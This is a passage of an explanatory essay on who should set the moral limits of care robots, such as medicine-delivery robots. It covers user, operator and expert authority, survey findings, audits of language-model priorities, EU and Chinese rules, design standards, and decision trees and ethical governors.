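3. Tell her in detail, and let her set it in consultation with experts.
4. Tell her in detail, and let her set or override it alone.

Millar fills in the form for Mia and finds the last two acceptable. C-bot works in her home, where a visiting nurse would advise her about drinking but leave the decision to her. Mia could also hurt herself while drunk with or without a robot. To protect the company, C-bot could ask her to perform a task equivalent to getting up for another drink, and refuse her the drink if she failed.

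The form requires a company to write its fear of lawsuits next to Mia's wishes, so that everyone can compare them. It also offers more options than obedience and refusal. But the safeguard undoes part of the result, because a designer has to decide how drunk is too drunk. The task also can't be getting up for a drink, since Mia has a broken pelvis and couldn't do that even when sober. Much also depends on the comparison the team picks. In a hospital, a nurse would give Mia alcohol only as long as it did more good than harm, so a team that used the hospital as its model could justify cutting her off. Millar accepts that results will vary with local custom, and in 2016 he had not yet tested the form in a design office.

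### Limits on the user's authority

The user's claim to set the limits rests on consent and on her stake in the outcome. The resident decides whether to take the tablet, and any refusal the robot reports is hers. But Millar's argument shows only that designers have no special authority over hard cases, not that users have it. In the tunnel case, the child has as much to lose as the passenger but no say in the decision.

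Another of Millar's cases involves a social robot. Steve buys Jibo, a small talking robot for the home, partly to help him with dating. While he cooks, Jibo chats with the woman he has brought home, analyses what it can learn about her, and tells her some of Steve's secrets to improve his chances. Millar objects that Steve has no say over what Jibo reveals. A menu of options would give him that say, but it would leave his date worse off, because the robot would then manipulate her to his specification. Millar acknowledges the manipulation and sets it aside as a further problem, but it is a reason not to let Steve set all the limits.

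A resident's medical choices can also endanger other people. If she refuses treatment for infectious tuberculosis, she puts everyone in the dayroom at risk, so she shouldn't be able to set the robot to keep her refusal from the nurse.

Millar proposes the term "moral users" for everyone whose moral situation a technology changes. One of his examples is Jane, who is dying of cancer and wants her implanted defibrillator switched off so that it won't shock her at the moment of death. Her physician regards this as a kind of assisted suicide and refuses. Jane, her physician and her partner all count as moral users. The term helps a designer list the people affected, but not decide whose wish prevails when they disagree.

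The user may also be unable to decide. It is doubtful that Mia is governing herself, because on reflection she may well wish she didn't want the drink. The doubt is greater with dementia, since a resident may refuse a tablet because she thinks it is poison or that she took it an hour ago. The robot would neglect her by treating this as a considered refusal. But some residents on the dementia ward can still make such choices, and the home would take those away if it treated every refusal as confusion.

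A clinician should therefore judge her capacity for each particular decision, because a woman who can't follow an explanation of her heart drug may still know that she doesn't want to be woken at six. The robot and the home's manager are poor candidates, since the manager may prefer whichever answer makes less work. She can also record her wishes while she is well and name a relative to speak for her. But if she once asked for firm reminders and now cries when the robot comes in, it isn't obvious that her earlier wish should take priority.

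### What operators and care staff can add

The care home is responsible for its residents' daily care. When a resident comes back from hospital with a new drug, the manager can change the robot's settings that afternoon. The operator often also owns the robot, and Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) raises the question of whether ownership should count. Owning the robot gives a home or a relative control over the machine, including the right to send it back. But just as a hospital has no say over a patient's medical choices because it owns the bed, the robot's owner gains no say over another adult's.

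Operators go wrong mainly by choosing limits that are convenient for them. To protect itself, a care home that fears complaints might set the robot to report every refusal by a resident. A home with only one nurse at night might have it report almost none, because nobody could respond. Either setting could be mistaken for a judgement about the resident's welfare.

The people who work beside a robot see it differently from the manager who buys it. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people with professional experience in health care, 152 in the United States and the rest in Mexico and Chile. Each watched videos of four kinds of robot, for delivering supplies, helping patients into bed, monitoring vital signs and assisting with walking. Average overall ratings were about 5.5 to 6.6 on a seven-point scale. Participants were less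 sure that they would use the robots themselves. Their stated intentions to do so averaged 4.3 to 4.9 in the United States and 3.5 to 3.8 in the other two countries.

In written answers, participants often insisted that staff must be able to intervene and that caregivers should keep responsibility for decisions about patients' health. Some asked who would take the blame if a robot brought the wrong drug. Many in both groups distrusted the use of robots with psychiatric patients and children, who may not understand what a robot is. On fairness, Americans tended to worry about biased algorithms, while Mexicans and Chileans worried about who could afford a robot.

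These answers support giving staff a modest role in setting limits. None of the four robots had to respond to a refusal, and Londoño and colleagues didn't ask patients. A nurse may also want to keep control of a decision that a resident would rather make alone.

### Experts and the choice of an ethical theory

A doctor can explain the effects of a missed dose, which rules out many bad settings. Ethicists can notice conflicts that engineers miss. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose placing an ethicist on the design team, and doubt that a little training could equip engineers to do the same work. Millar thinks there are too few ethicists for this. He would have them take the hardest cases, write standard procedures for the common ones, and train designers to follow those procedures, as clinical ethicists already do in large hospitals.

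Experts are good at listing the values and ethical issues that social robots raise. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, compiled a list of values from 43 publications on social robots, had two focus groups of technology ethicists review it, and turned the result into a web tool for researchers. All 43 publications were written by people working in North America or Western Europe, so the list may leave out what matters to people elsewhere. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and counted at least 60 broad ethical aspects. They left conflicts between groups of people unsettled, and they didn't weigh the arguments because no accepted method for doing so exists. A manager who reads the review will know much better what could go wrong, but will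 still have to decide whether to tell the daughter.

An ethical theory could supply the missing order of priority, but then Tonkens's problem returns, since nobody can settle which theory to program. Whoever picks the theory also largely decides what happens to a clear-headed resident who refuses her heart drug on the medicine round. A robot built on utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total effect on welfare, would report her whenever the expected benefit exceeded the distress. A robot built on Kant's ethics would give far more weight to her decision, as a rational person, about her own body.

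Tonkens adds that the theory must permit people to build the robot. Kant's ethics might fail this test, because a Kantian moral agent must be rational and free, and it seems wrong to create such a being merely to carry tablets. Other philosophers deny that an engineer who built one would do anything wrong.

Some people outside philosophy also worry about whose morality a robot would follow. Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025), in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, asked 271 Swedish-speaking adults, three quarters of them aged 18 to 25, to imagine one of six kinds of robot and rate how much of each mental ability it should have, from 0 to 100. Abilities such as planning, logical reasoning and disapproving of immoral actions averaged about 69 to 76 for every robot except the cleaning robot, where they averaged 58.5. Abilities such as feeling happiness or pain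 averaged below 29 for every robot except the companion robot, where they averaged 41.6. The first set of averages mixes moral abilities with planning, so it doesn't measure how much moral judgement people want, but 16 of the 84 people who left a usable comment raised concerns about morality. One of them asked who says that the programmer's view is right, and another thought that anything that can't be held accountable shouldn't make moral decisions.

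A care home can avoid part of Tonkens's problem because it needs rules for only one job and can do without a complete moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept a rule forbidding a robot to hold a resident down, though they would give different reasons for it.

### Asking the public

If people with different moral views can agree on particular rules, a designer could find those rules by asking them. Rules that many people accept are also more legitimate than one engineer's, because they are less arbitrary. Vanderelst and Willems ran a survey to see whether people do agree. They expected that if people disagreed widely, users might have to adjust their robots substantially before putting them to work.

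Their respondents read about Annie, who refuses medicine that would prevent an illness. The illness varied across eight cases, from one that would hardly affect her to severely disabling ones, but was never fatal. In each case, respondents marked which of twelve actions would be permissible for a robot. Six threatened her privacy, such as recording the refusal or informing her doctor, and six threatened her freedom, from asking again to physically restraining her. The researchers kept responses from 223 of the 304 people who completed the survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All 223 were in the United States.

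Respondents also ranked the actions by how intrusive they were. On a measure that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, they reached 0.64 for the threats to freedom and only 0.37 for the threats to privacy. They agreed more about what was permissible in some cases. For about half of the combinations of action and illness, agreement exceeded 75%, and the researchers drew five rules from these:

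- The robot should always ask again.
- It should never restrain her.
- If she risks acute schizophrenia, it should always do something.
- If the illness is severe, it should record the refusal and inform her doctor, someone she trusts, or both.
- If the illness is less severe, it should never restrict her freedom.

The rules are clear enough to program, and anyone can read them and object. But respondents did not agree on whether the robot may record or pass on a refusal when the illness is mild, which is the question a care home would face most often. They also saw nothing wrong with asking again, whereas the Andersons count excessive reminding as a violation of the patient's autonomy. Half of the respondents were 34 or younger, few worked in health care, and none would have to live with the robot. Even a large majority can't consent on Annie's behalf. The researchers plausibly expect people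 to agree more about a real robot in a known setting, since each respondent had to imagine the missing details, but the survey didn't test this.

In discussion, people can find options that a questionnaire leaves out. Researchers on ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robot companion for older people, held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain. The 123 participants were older people, relatives and friends who looked after them, and paid carers. In one case they discussed, a man named Louis often falls, usually gets up by himself, and doesn't want the robot to alert his family.

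The predominant feeling in all the groups was that the robot should call for help if Louis couldn't get up, whatever he had said. But participants also tried to leave him some control. They suggested that the robot could wait, perhaps for ten minutes, and that Louis could choose someone other than his daughters-in-law for it to call. On most other matters, participants thought the older person's wishes should prevail if persuasion failed, although paid carers were less willing than relatives to give way. Many accepted that health professionals could see what the robot recorded but objected to relatives seeing it.

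Participants often assumed that the older person had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived and could fairly be held to them. How much such an agreement counts depends on what happens to someone who refuses. One paid carer would have told Louis that without the alerts the carers could no longer support him at home. If he agreed for that reason, he would have consented, but only to avoid losing that support.

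The researchers had already proposed that autonomy should usually take priority, and they searched the transcripts for the values in that proposal. The participants hadn't seen the proposal, so the agreement the researchers found is some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than if someone with no theory to test had found it.

### Priorities that nobody chose

A robot can have priorities even if nobody sets them. Many robots now hold conversations using a language model, which learns from human writing and usually also from people's ratings of its answers. This training leaves the model with tendencies about whom to help first. If the designer, operator and user give no instructions on this, those tendencies determine the robot's priorities, even if the model's supplier never considered the question.

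Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, measured such tendencies in GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot must choose whom to help first, such as three residents with dementia or one, a child or a grandparent, or a chief executive or a homeless patient who both need rehabilitation. They presented each scenario in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, with four styles of instruction. Each model answered every combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions in total.

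The comparison data came from the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. On balance, people in all four countries preferred to spare the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status, but the strength of these preferences varied. On a scale from 0 (the weakest preference among 117 countries) to 1 (the strongest), the preference for sparing more people scored 0.68 in the United States and 0 in Japan.

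Ng and Kasneci tested whether the models reproduced the order of the countries. Americans have the stronger preference for larger groups, so a model that follows the local pattern should favour the larger group more often in the American version than in the Japanese one. If it does, that pair of countries is concordant. If it does the reverse, the pair is discordant, and if it favours the group equally often in both, the pair is tied. The score is a version of a statistic called Kendall's tau:

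τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant + tied)

Scores range from −1 for a perfect reversal to 1 for a perfect match. A model that always helps the larger group, whatever the country, ties all six pairs and scores 0. The models together scored 0.086 over 864 pairs, so their choices hardly reflected the differences between countries. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315, and the other three scored between −0.051 and 0.069.

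Ng and Kasneci counted how often a model both placed a country correctly relative to the others and favoured the side its people favour. Models did both in about 31% of the English cases and 32% of the Spanish, but only 19% of the Chinese and 17% of the Japanese. Even the English figure overstates how well the models did, since in about two thirds of those successes they had picked the same side nearly every time.

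A company that used GPT-4o for both rehabilitation and ticketing, for example, would have had opposite policies on status without choosing either. In the rehabilitation scenario, GPT-4o usually helped the homeless patient before the chief executive, but at the ticket desk it nearly always helped a celebrity before an ordinary traveller.

Telling the models to reason step by step sometimes made them follow the countries' order less well. Only examples that described local tendencies consistently helped them follow it. Because those examples contained strong hints about the answer, the improvement mostly shows that someone has to state the priority.

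The benchmark may not apply to robots, because people may think differently about whom a robot should help first than about whom a car should kill. More importantly, a common preference can be unjust. A robot that served rich patients first would be discriminating even if most local people approved. Ng and Kasneci treat the benchmark as a description of what people prefer and want such audits to work alongside rights-based limits. The four models are also several generations old, and newer ones may have different tendencies. An operator should therefore test the model used in the robot, and the designer should write down the priorities that matter, for instance in a robot constitution.

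### Dividing the decisions about medicine

The medicine robot's designer is well placed to forbid restraint, but should not decide whether a particular woman's daughter hears about her vitamin pills. Different people can therefore set different limits on the robot, as in this proposal for a care home.

| Level | Who decides | What they decide | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every robot | The designer, within the law and after consulting patients, carers and the public | The robot never restrains a resident, forces a tablet on her or hides one in her food. It tells her what it reports and to whom. If she says she no longer wants to live, it gets a person. | Leave a priority to the language model's training |
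| The operator's settings | The care home, with a prescriber's advice on each drug | How soon the nurse hears of a missed dose, the largest number of reminders, and what happens when no nurse is free | Report earlier than the risk of the drug justifies, or share refusals with relatives for convenience |
| The user's settings | The resident, or whoever lawfully speaks for her if she lacks capacity | When and how the robot reminds her, any smaller number of reminders, whether refusals of low-risk pills stay private, and which relatives hear anything | Hide a refusal that puts other people in danger |
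| Conflicts | A named clinician who doesn't report to the home's manager, with someone to speak for the resident | Whether she has the capacity to make this decision, and disputes between her, her family and the home | Override a competent refusal of treatment |

For a vitamin pill, the resident decides nearly everything through her own settings. She can ask for one reminder after breakfast and no report, and neither her daughter nor the manager can change that.

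The heart drug is a harder case. The home may have good reason to tell the nurse about every refusal, and the survey about Annie suggests that many people would accept this if the likely illness were severe. A report doesn't force the resident to take the drug, but it brings a nurse to her door, which a competent woman who has thought about it may not want. The table lets her take the matter to the clinician. If she understands the risk and still wants the reports to stop, they should stop. This resembles the third response on Millar's form, in which the user sets the feature in consultation with an expert. Until the clinician has seen her, the robot should keep reporting refusals of that drug, because an unwanted visit does less harm than a missed heart attack.

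The resident should learn all this before the robot first comes into her room. The ACCOMPANY researchers recommend that potential users hear what the robot can do, say which functions they would find useful, and learn how they can refuse or stop cooperating. They also suggest a trial period, and a meeting about removing the robot if the user keeps departing from the agreement. The agreement means little unless the home offers an acceptable alternative, such as a nurse who brings the tablets.

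In a private home, fewer people fill the roles. A daughter who buys the robot for her mother falls under the operator's row, so she can't have every refusal reported to herself, and the family doctor may have to settle disputes. The daughter can still threaten to stop paying for the robot unless her mother agrees to the reports. No setting prevents that, but the doctor might find out by asking the mother about the robot while the daughter is out of the room.

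## Limits fixed by governments and standards bodies

The designer, the care home and the resident can divide up only the decisions the law leaves to them. Governments have begun to write rules for robots and the AI inside them, and a company has to follow some of these even if its customers would prefer otherwise.

The rules differ widely in how binding they are, though news reports often don't make this clear. A company that breaks a binding law risks a fine or an order to take its robot off the market, but legislators often adopt a law years before parts of it take effect. A draft binds nobody, and a voluntary standard binds only those who promise to follow it, for instance in a contract between a designer and a care home.

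### Manipulation and disclosure in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law and covers software in robots as well as on screens. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

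The condition about harm matters in a care home. Suppose a robot tells a lonely resident that it will be sad if she cancels its subscription, and she keeps paying with money she needs for food. That could well be illegal. If the robot tells her it will be sad unless she takes her heart pill, that probably isn't illegal, because the pill does her good. The bans therefore don't cover most well-meant manipulation, the kind care staff are most likely to find tempting.

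The Act also forbids using AI in schools and workplaces to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a classroom robot may not scan pupils' faces to find out who is bored.

The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt points out. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Most people would see that a small plastic Nao robot is not human. But under the Act's preamble, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so a robot for a dementia ward should probably announce what it is.

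### Human oversight and high-risk robots

Human oversight means that people can watch, correct or stop a robot. The AI Act requires it only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The designer must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, avoid trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person, such as a nurse, to approve each decision in advance, so in Formosa's terms a human "on the loop" can be enough.

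A robot can be high-risk because of what it is used for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes grading students and recognising emotions from biometric data, but not looking after older people. A medicine robot would probably be high-risk if it analysed a resident's tone of voice to tell whether she was frightened, but probably not if it used only her words.

A robot can also be high-risk because of the kind of product it is. This applies if its AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment before sale under listed European law.

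The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. A private care home could therefore buy a new robot in 2029 that meets none of the Act's oversight requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

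The 2026 regulation also stopped the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation, a separate law on machines with powered moving parts, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and medical device law, as the trade association DIGITALEUROPE complained in *AI omnibus* (2026). Whether the medicine robot is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A company may therefore have to meet the Act's oversight requirements if it sells the robot for managing treatment, but may not have to if it sells much the same machine as a reminder service.

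The maker's stated purpose also affects what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's new definition, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The preamble excludes systems meant solely for convenience or user assistance. A maker could describe medicine reminders as a safety feature or as a convenience. But the definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger someone's health, so the maker's description alone can't exempt them.

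### Robots that keep learning

The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* says that the 2026 changes did not move this date. The regulation excludes many household appliances, so a robot for private homes may come under other product laws.

It has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which can change through learning. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep this data for a year in case an authority asks for it. If the safety function itself relies on self-evolving machine learning, an independent body must assess it before sale.

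These requirements clearly cover a robot that keeps learning from the residents it serves, but they may not cover one that a company trains in the factory and then leaves unchanged.

Even where these rules apply, they restrict moral decisions only slightly. A robot on a ward might learn that residents swallow their tablets sooner if it mentions calling their daughters. It could do this without leaving its task or its permitted area. The recording duty might not cover this behaviour either, since choosing what to say to a reluctant resident may not count as a safety function. Two other provisions are more relevant. Designers must take account of the psychological stress that dealing with a machine can cause, and where relevant the machine must tell people clearly what it is going to do and why.

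### China's guidelines and planned standard

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. The state-run newspaper Global Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should keep robots effectively supervised by people and let people take control of a robot, pause it or shut it down. Developers of highly autonomous robots, such as those that keep learning, should also define which decisions the robot may make itself, which are reserved for people, and when a person must confirm. The technology site IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* adds that a robot's degree of autonomy should help determine its risk grade and how closely people supervise it.

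A developer that followed this advice would have to say what its robot decides alone, but could set that boundary anywhere. It could make the robot ask for confirmation before every message to a relative, or only before physical contact. The Andersons' medicine robot might not need confirmation points at all, because it doesn't keep learning while in use.

The guidelines are firmer about companionship. Developers must not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment, and an inspector could check this by examining how the company trains and measures the robot. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should prevent emotional manipulation by robots that serve children, older people or people with disabilities. The report mentions no threshold of significant harm, so this advice may well cover the case of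 the sad voice and the heart pill, which European law probably permits.

The guidelines are probably advisory. Liu's *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》发布* reports that an earlier guideline on brain-computer interfaces, from the same ethics subcommittee, was for researchers' reference. But the 2023 measures *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies told institutions to follow, require ethics review of research with human participants. A company that tested a medicine robot on care home residents would need such a review, and the reviewers could use the new guidelines as a checklist.

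Two days after the guidelines appeared, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a proposal for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Writing for the state news agency Xinhua, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, list what it would require:

- The robot keeps reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It does not induce emotional dependence, and its maker limits "excessive" emotional companionship.
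- The user can turn off its emotional mode with one touch and must actively confirm any intimate physical contact.
- It protects people automatically in private situations, encrypts biometric data and deletes stored data within set times.
- It has a unique identifier that nobody can alter, which would help investigators trace who is responsible after an incident.

The companies UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026).

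Zhou and Zhang describe the consultation from 3 to 9 December as being about a plan to write the standard. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) instead describes "draft standards" open for consultation. It also describes periodic reminders that the robot isn't human, while Zhou and Zhang describe continuous ones. A designer should not build to either version yet. The ministry has allotted 18 months for writing each of the nine humanoid standards it is planning, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026).

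The planned standard would cover only humanoid robots. It would presumably exclude Paro, the robot seal, although people can become attached to it too.

China also has binding rules on AI companion services. Just Security dates them to 10 April 2026, and Xinhua (2026) reported their rollout on 15 July. Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. Task-focused services such as customer service and workplace assistants are exempt, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*. If a robot that delivers medicine also keeps residents company, its provider may have to plan for a resident telling it she no longer wants to live. A robot that only delivers medicine might be exempt, even though a resident could tell it the same thing.

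### Voluntary standards

Standards bodies publish more detailed advice on design. BS 8611, a British guide revised in 2023, advises makers to handle ethical harm much as safety engineers handle injury, by listing the ways a robot could deceive people, invade their privacy or make them dependent, then estimating and reducing each risk. For the medicine robot, the list might include the risk that a resident takes tablets she doesn't want because she thinks the robot will otherwise get into trouble.

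IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a process for the whole design project. The team studies where people will use the system, asks those affected what they value, ranks the values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. The team looks for values using several ethical theories, including utilitarianism and duty-based ethics, so it doesn't have to solve Tonkens's problem of choosing one. But it still has to rank the values, so two companies could follow the process faithfully and rank health and privacy in opposite orders.

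IEEE 7001, also from 2021, makes transparency measurable. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. A maker or buyer decides which level each group needs. At a low level, a user gets written information. At higher levels, she can ask the system why it has just done something, or what it would do in a situation she describes. A resident could then find out, before she refused anything, whether the robot would report her.

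ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a physical safety standard. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots that are not medical devices. To meet it, makers must assess hazards, including those from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions, and protect people against them. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally, so a buyer should ask which edition a maker used. A robot clearly fails this standard if it hits a resident with a tray it is carrying, but probably not if it emails her daughter.

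ISO is also preparing *Design guidelines for biomimetic humanoid agent*. These will offer general principles for developers without detailed requirements.

### What the medicine robot may still decide

Even a company that followed every one of these documents would have many moral choices left.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: bans on manipulation | In force | Whether the robot may use guilt or affection to get a resident to take a pill that helps her |
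| AI Act: human oversight | Adopted, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Which refusals the nurse hears about, and how soon |
| Machinery Regulation | Adopted, but applies from 20 January 2027 | How hard the robot may press her within its task |
| China's companion rules | In force | Whether a medicine robot counts as a companion |
| China's robot guidelines | Probably advisory | Where a person must confirm |
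| China's humanoid standard | Planned, text not yet written | How much companionship is excessive |
| BS 8611, IEEE 7000 and 7001, ISO 13482 | Voluntary | Which value comes first when her health and her freedom conflict |

Older laws that never mention robots settle some of these questions better. In most European countries, a competent adult may refuse treatment, whether a nurse or a machine offers it. European data protection law gives health information special protection, so the care home needs a legal ground, such as the resident's explicit consent, to tell her daughter about the refusals.

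Neither law limits how many times the robot may repeat a reminder. One company could allow two reminders and another ten, and both could still have an override button, a certificate and a robot that introduces itself as a robot. These rules also generally do not determine whether the nurse should be told about a missed vitamin pill. For a heart drug, duties of care may favour reporting, but the home must still choose whether to tell the nurse at once or give the resident an hour to change her mind.

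### Whether governments should set more of the limits

Competition is a good reason for public rules. A robot that makes people attached to it may sell better, so a company that avoids this can lose customers to one that doesn't. A ban on optimising for attachment removes the problem if it applies to every company. Public rules can also protect people who have no contract covering the robot, such as a resident whose roommate's robot records the room. They are also needed because few residents could find out for themselves what a company trained its robot to achieve.

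Industry influence is a concern, although engineers from robot companies know things that officials don't, such as whether a robot can reliably recognise a private situation. UBTech is helping to draft a standard against emotional dependence while selling lifelike companion robots, with premium versions priced at around $137,000 according to Eastern Eye. The one-touch switch may suit such a company because it leaves the user to end the attachment, and the most attached users are the least likely to press it. There is no evidence that UBTech asked for the switch, and the same proposal would forbid robots to induce dependence at all. Care home residents and their families should also help with the drafting. Digital Watch's *Safety and ethics standards for robotics established in China* lists users among the more than 120 organisations behind China's broader system of humanoid standards, but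 it describes them as industry users.

DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the removal of machinery from the EU AI Act's direct requirements as a win for manufacturers, and estimated that it would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. An article in Social Europe called the same change "so concerning" because workers can be injured or killed when safety-critical AI fails. The Commission could still satisfy both sides by writing equally strict requirements into the Machinery Regulation. But both arguments are about costs and injuries, and neither would help a resident who wants her refusals kept private.

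Public rules also arrive late. Global Times (2026) reports that China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expects over 100,000 for the full year, so many will be in use before the ethics standard exists. Europe's exemption for models already on sale adds to the delay. But if the rules were written faster, a standard based on this year's robots might require a button that makes little sense on later ones.

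Vague wording can be useful because a legislature can't foresee every situation on a ward. A broad term such as "significant harm" lets courts and regulators deal with cases that nobody imagined, but until they do, each company interprets the term for itself. For example, if a robot must get confirmation before "intimate physical contact", the term could cover helping a resident out of the bath. The robot would then have to ask her each time, and a resident with dementia might confirm without understanding the question.

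Governments can require every robot to disclose that it is a machine and to let people stop it, and they can forbid companies from designing robots to make people dependent on them. For decisions that depend on the resident, such as how many reminders to give, governments could require companies to publish which ones each robot makes alone and which ones a person must confirm. China's guidelines already ask some developers to define these limits. Publishing them would let a care home compare robots before buying one, and let a resident object before one came into her room.

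## Building limits into the robot's control system

A limit that a company publishes has no effect until engineers build it into the robot's control system, the software that turns sensor readings into actions. They can use anything from a few yes-or-no questions to a program that learns a principle from moral cases. With more complex methods, the robot can respond to more situations, but its behavior is harder to predict.

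### Decision trees

The simplest method is a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Bendel (2017) designed one in *LADYBIRD* for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. Colour sensors would detect red or yellow, pattern recognition would measure the spots, and image recognition would identify the whole animal. Bendel wants to combine all three because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

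Following the tree, the robot checks whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal, then how big it is. A cat is too big for the robot to suck up, so it can keep cleaning. If the animal is a ladybird, the robot stops and, if necessary, tells anyone at home. Bendel attaches numbered notes giving the reasons for each branch, some moral and others about cost or safe operation. The maker can print these notes in the manual, so a buyer who disagrees with the robot's behaviour can find the branch responsible.

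Bendel calls the moral assumptions in the tree crude and doesn't expect everyone to share them. He thinks only the morality of the residents and owners counts in a household, so companies can sell different versions, including one for people who want spiders sucked up. This is plausible for spiders and insects but works less well for medicine, where a daughter who owns the robot may want something different from the mother who lives with it. In early 2017 LADYBIRD was still a plan, which Bendel had advertised as a student project.

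A tree for the medicine robot could be almost as short:

1. Has the resident taken the tablet? If so, record it and leave.
2. Has she said that she no longer wants to live? If so, get a person.
3. Is the drug on the prescriber's high-risk list? If so, tell the nurse that she refused it.
4. Has the robot already reminded her twice? If so, leave her alone. If not, remind her later.

A nurse could learn this tree in a minute and predict what the robot will do. But if the resident says her vitamin pills make her sick, no branch covers this, and the robot will come back later to remind her to take them. The designer can add a question about side effects, and then others about visitors, sleep and swallowing, but ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 sets of answers. The tree also depends on the robot's sensors, starting with the first question. A robot that can't detect a tablet tucked into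 a cheek will record it as swallowed.

### Ethical governors

An ethical governor is a separate software component that checks each proposed action against limits and can block or replace it. For example, if the medicine robot's planning software proposes a third reminder, the governor blocks it because the limit is two. Because the governor is separate, engineers can improve the planning software without rewriting the limits.

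The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed the ethical governor to let armed military robots use lethal force only when this satisfied constraints based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Sharkey describes how Arkin tested it in simulated missions.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, explains the appeal of constraints, which state what must never happen. If the software enforces a constraint, the robot cannot reach the forbidden state, and it can report which constraint blocked an action. But constraints can be hard to write. Nallur knows of no governor that could judge whether an attack is proportionate to its military aim. In a care home, "send nothing to the daughter" works as a constraint, but "don't nag" first requires someone to decide how many reminders count as nagging.

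Arkin later worked with Jaeeun Shim on a governor for a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stop a patient's face from showing what she feels, so caregivers misread her and may treat her with less respect. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes how the robot intervenes when either person's dignity is at risk. Unlike the military governor, which could only permit or forbid an action, this one chooses what the robot says and does.

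It takes in sound from microphones, pressure readings from the patient's seat and information from her medical record. It then checks six rules. The robot intervenes if:

- the patient speaks much louder than her own average for too long (the robot measures the average in the first few minutes)
- she uses too many foul words
- she talks over the caregiver, other than to say "uh-huh" or the like
- she is silent for too long
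- she leaves her seat for too long before the session ends
- she or the caregiver faces a danger that someone has listed in advance.

For any of the first three, the robot turns its head towards the patient and says something like "Let's calm down now." If she is silent, it may ask whether she feels bad, or tell a joke. When several rules apply, the robot follows an expert's order of priority, with safety first, and picks at random between rules of equal priority. It also stops using a response that has already failed.

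Shim and Arkin took the rules from clinical literature, including a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse and general advice on handling angry patients. An expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and asked for changes so that the robot wouldn't blame patients and would give more weight to each patient's diagnosis.

The choice of rules is still one-sided. Shim and Arkin want to protect the dignity of both people, but the robot monitors only the patient under the first five rules. If the caregiver shouts at her, the robot does nothing unless someone has listed shouting as a danger. Parkinson's disease also often weakens the voice, so the robot could mistake a symptom for reluctance to talk. When a competent patient decides to leave, the robot calls her back to a session she is free to end, so the governor could make her less free even if it applied all six rules correctly.

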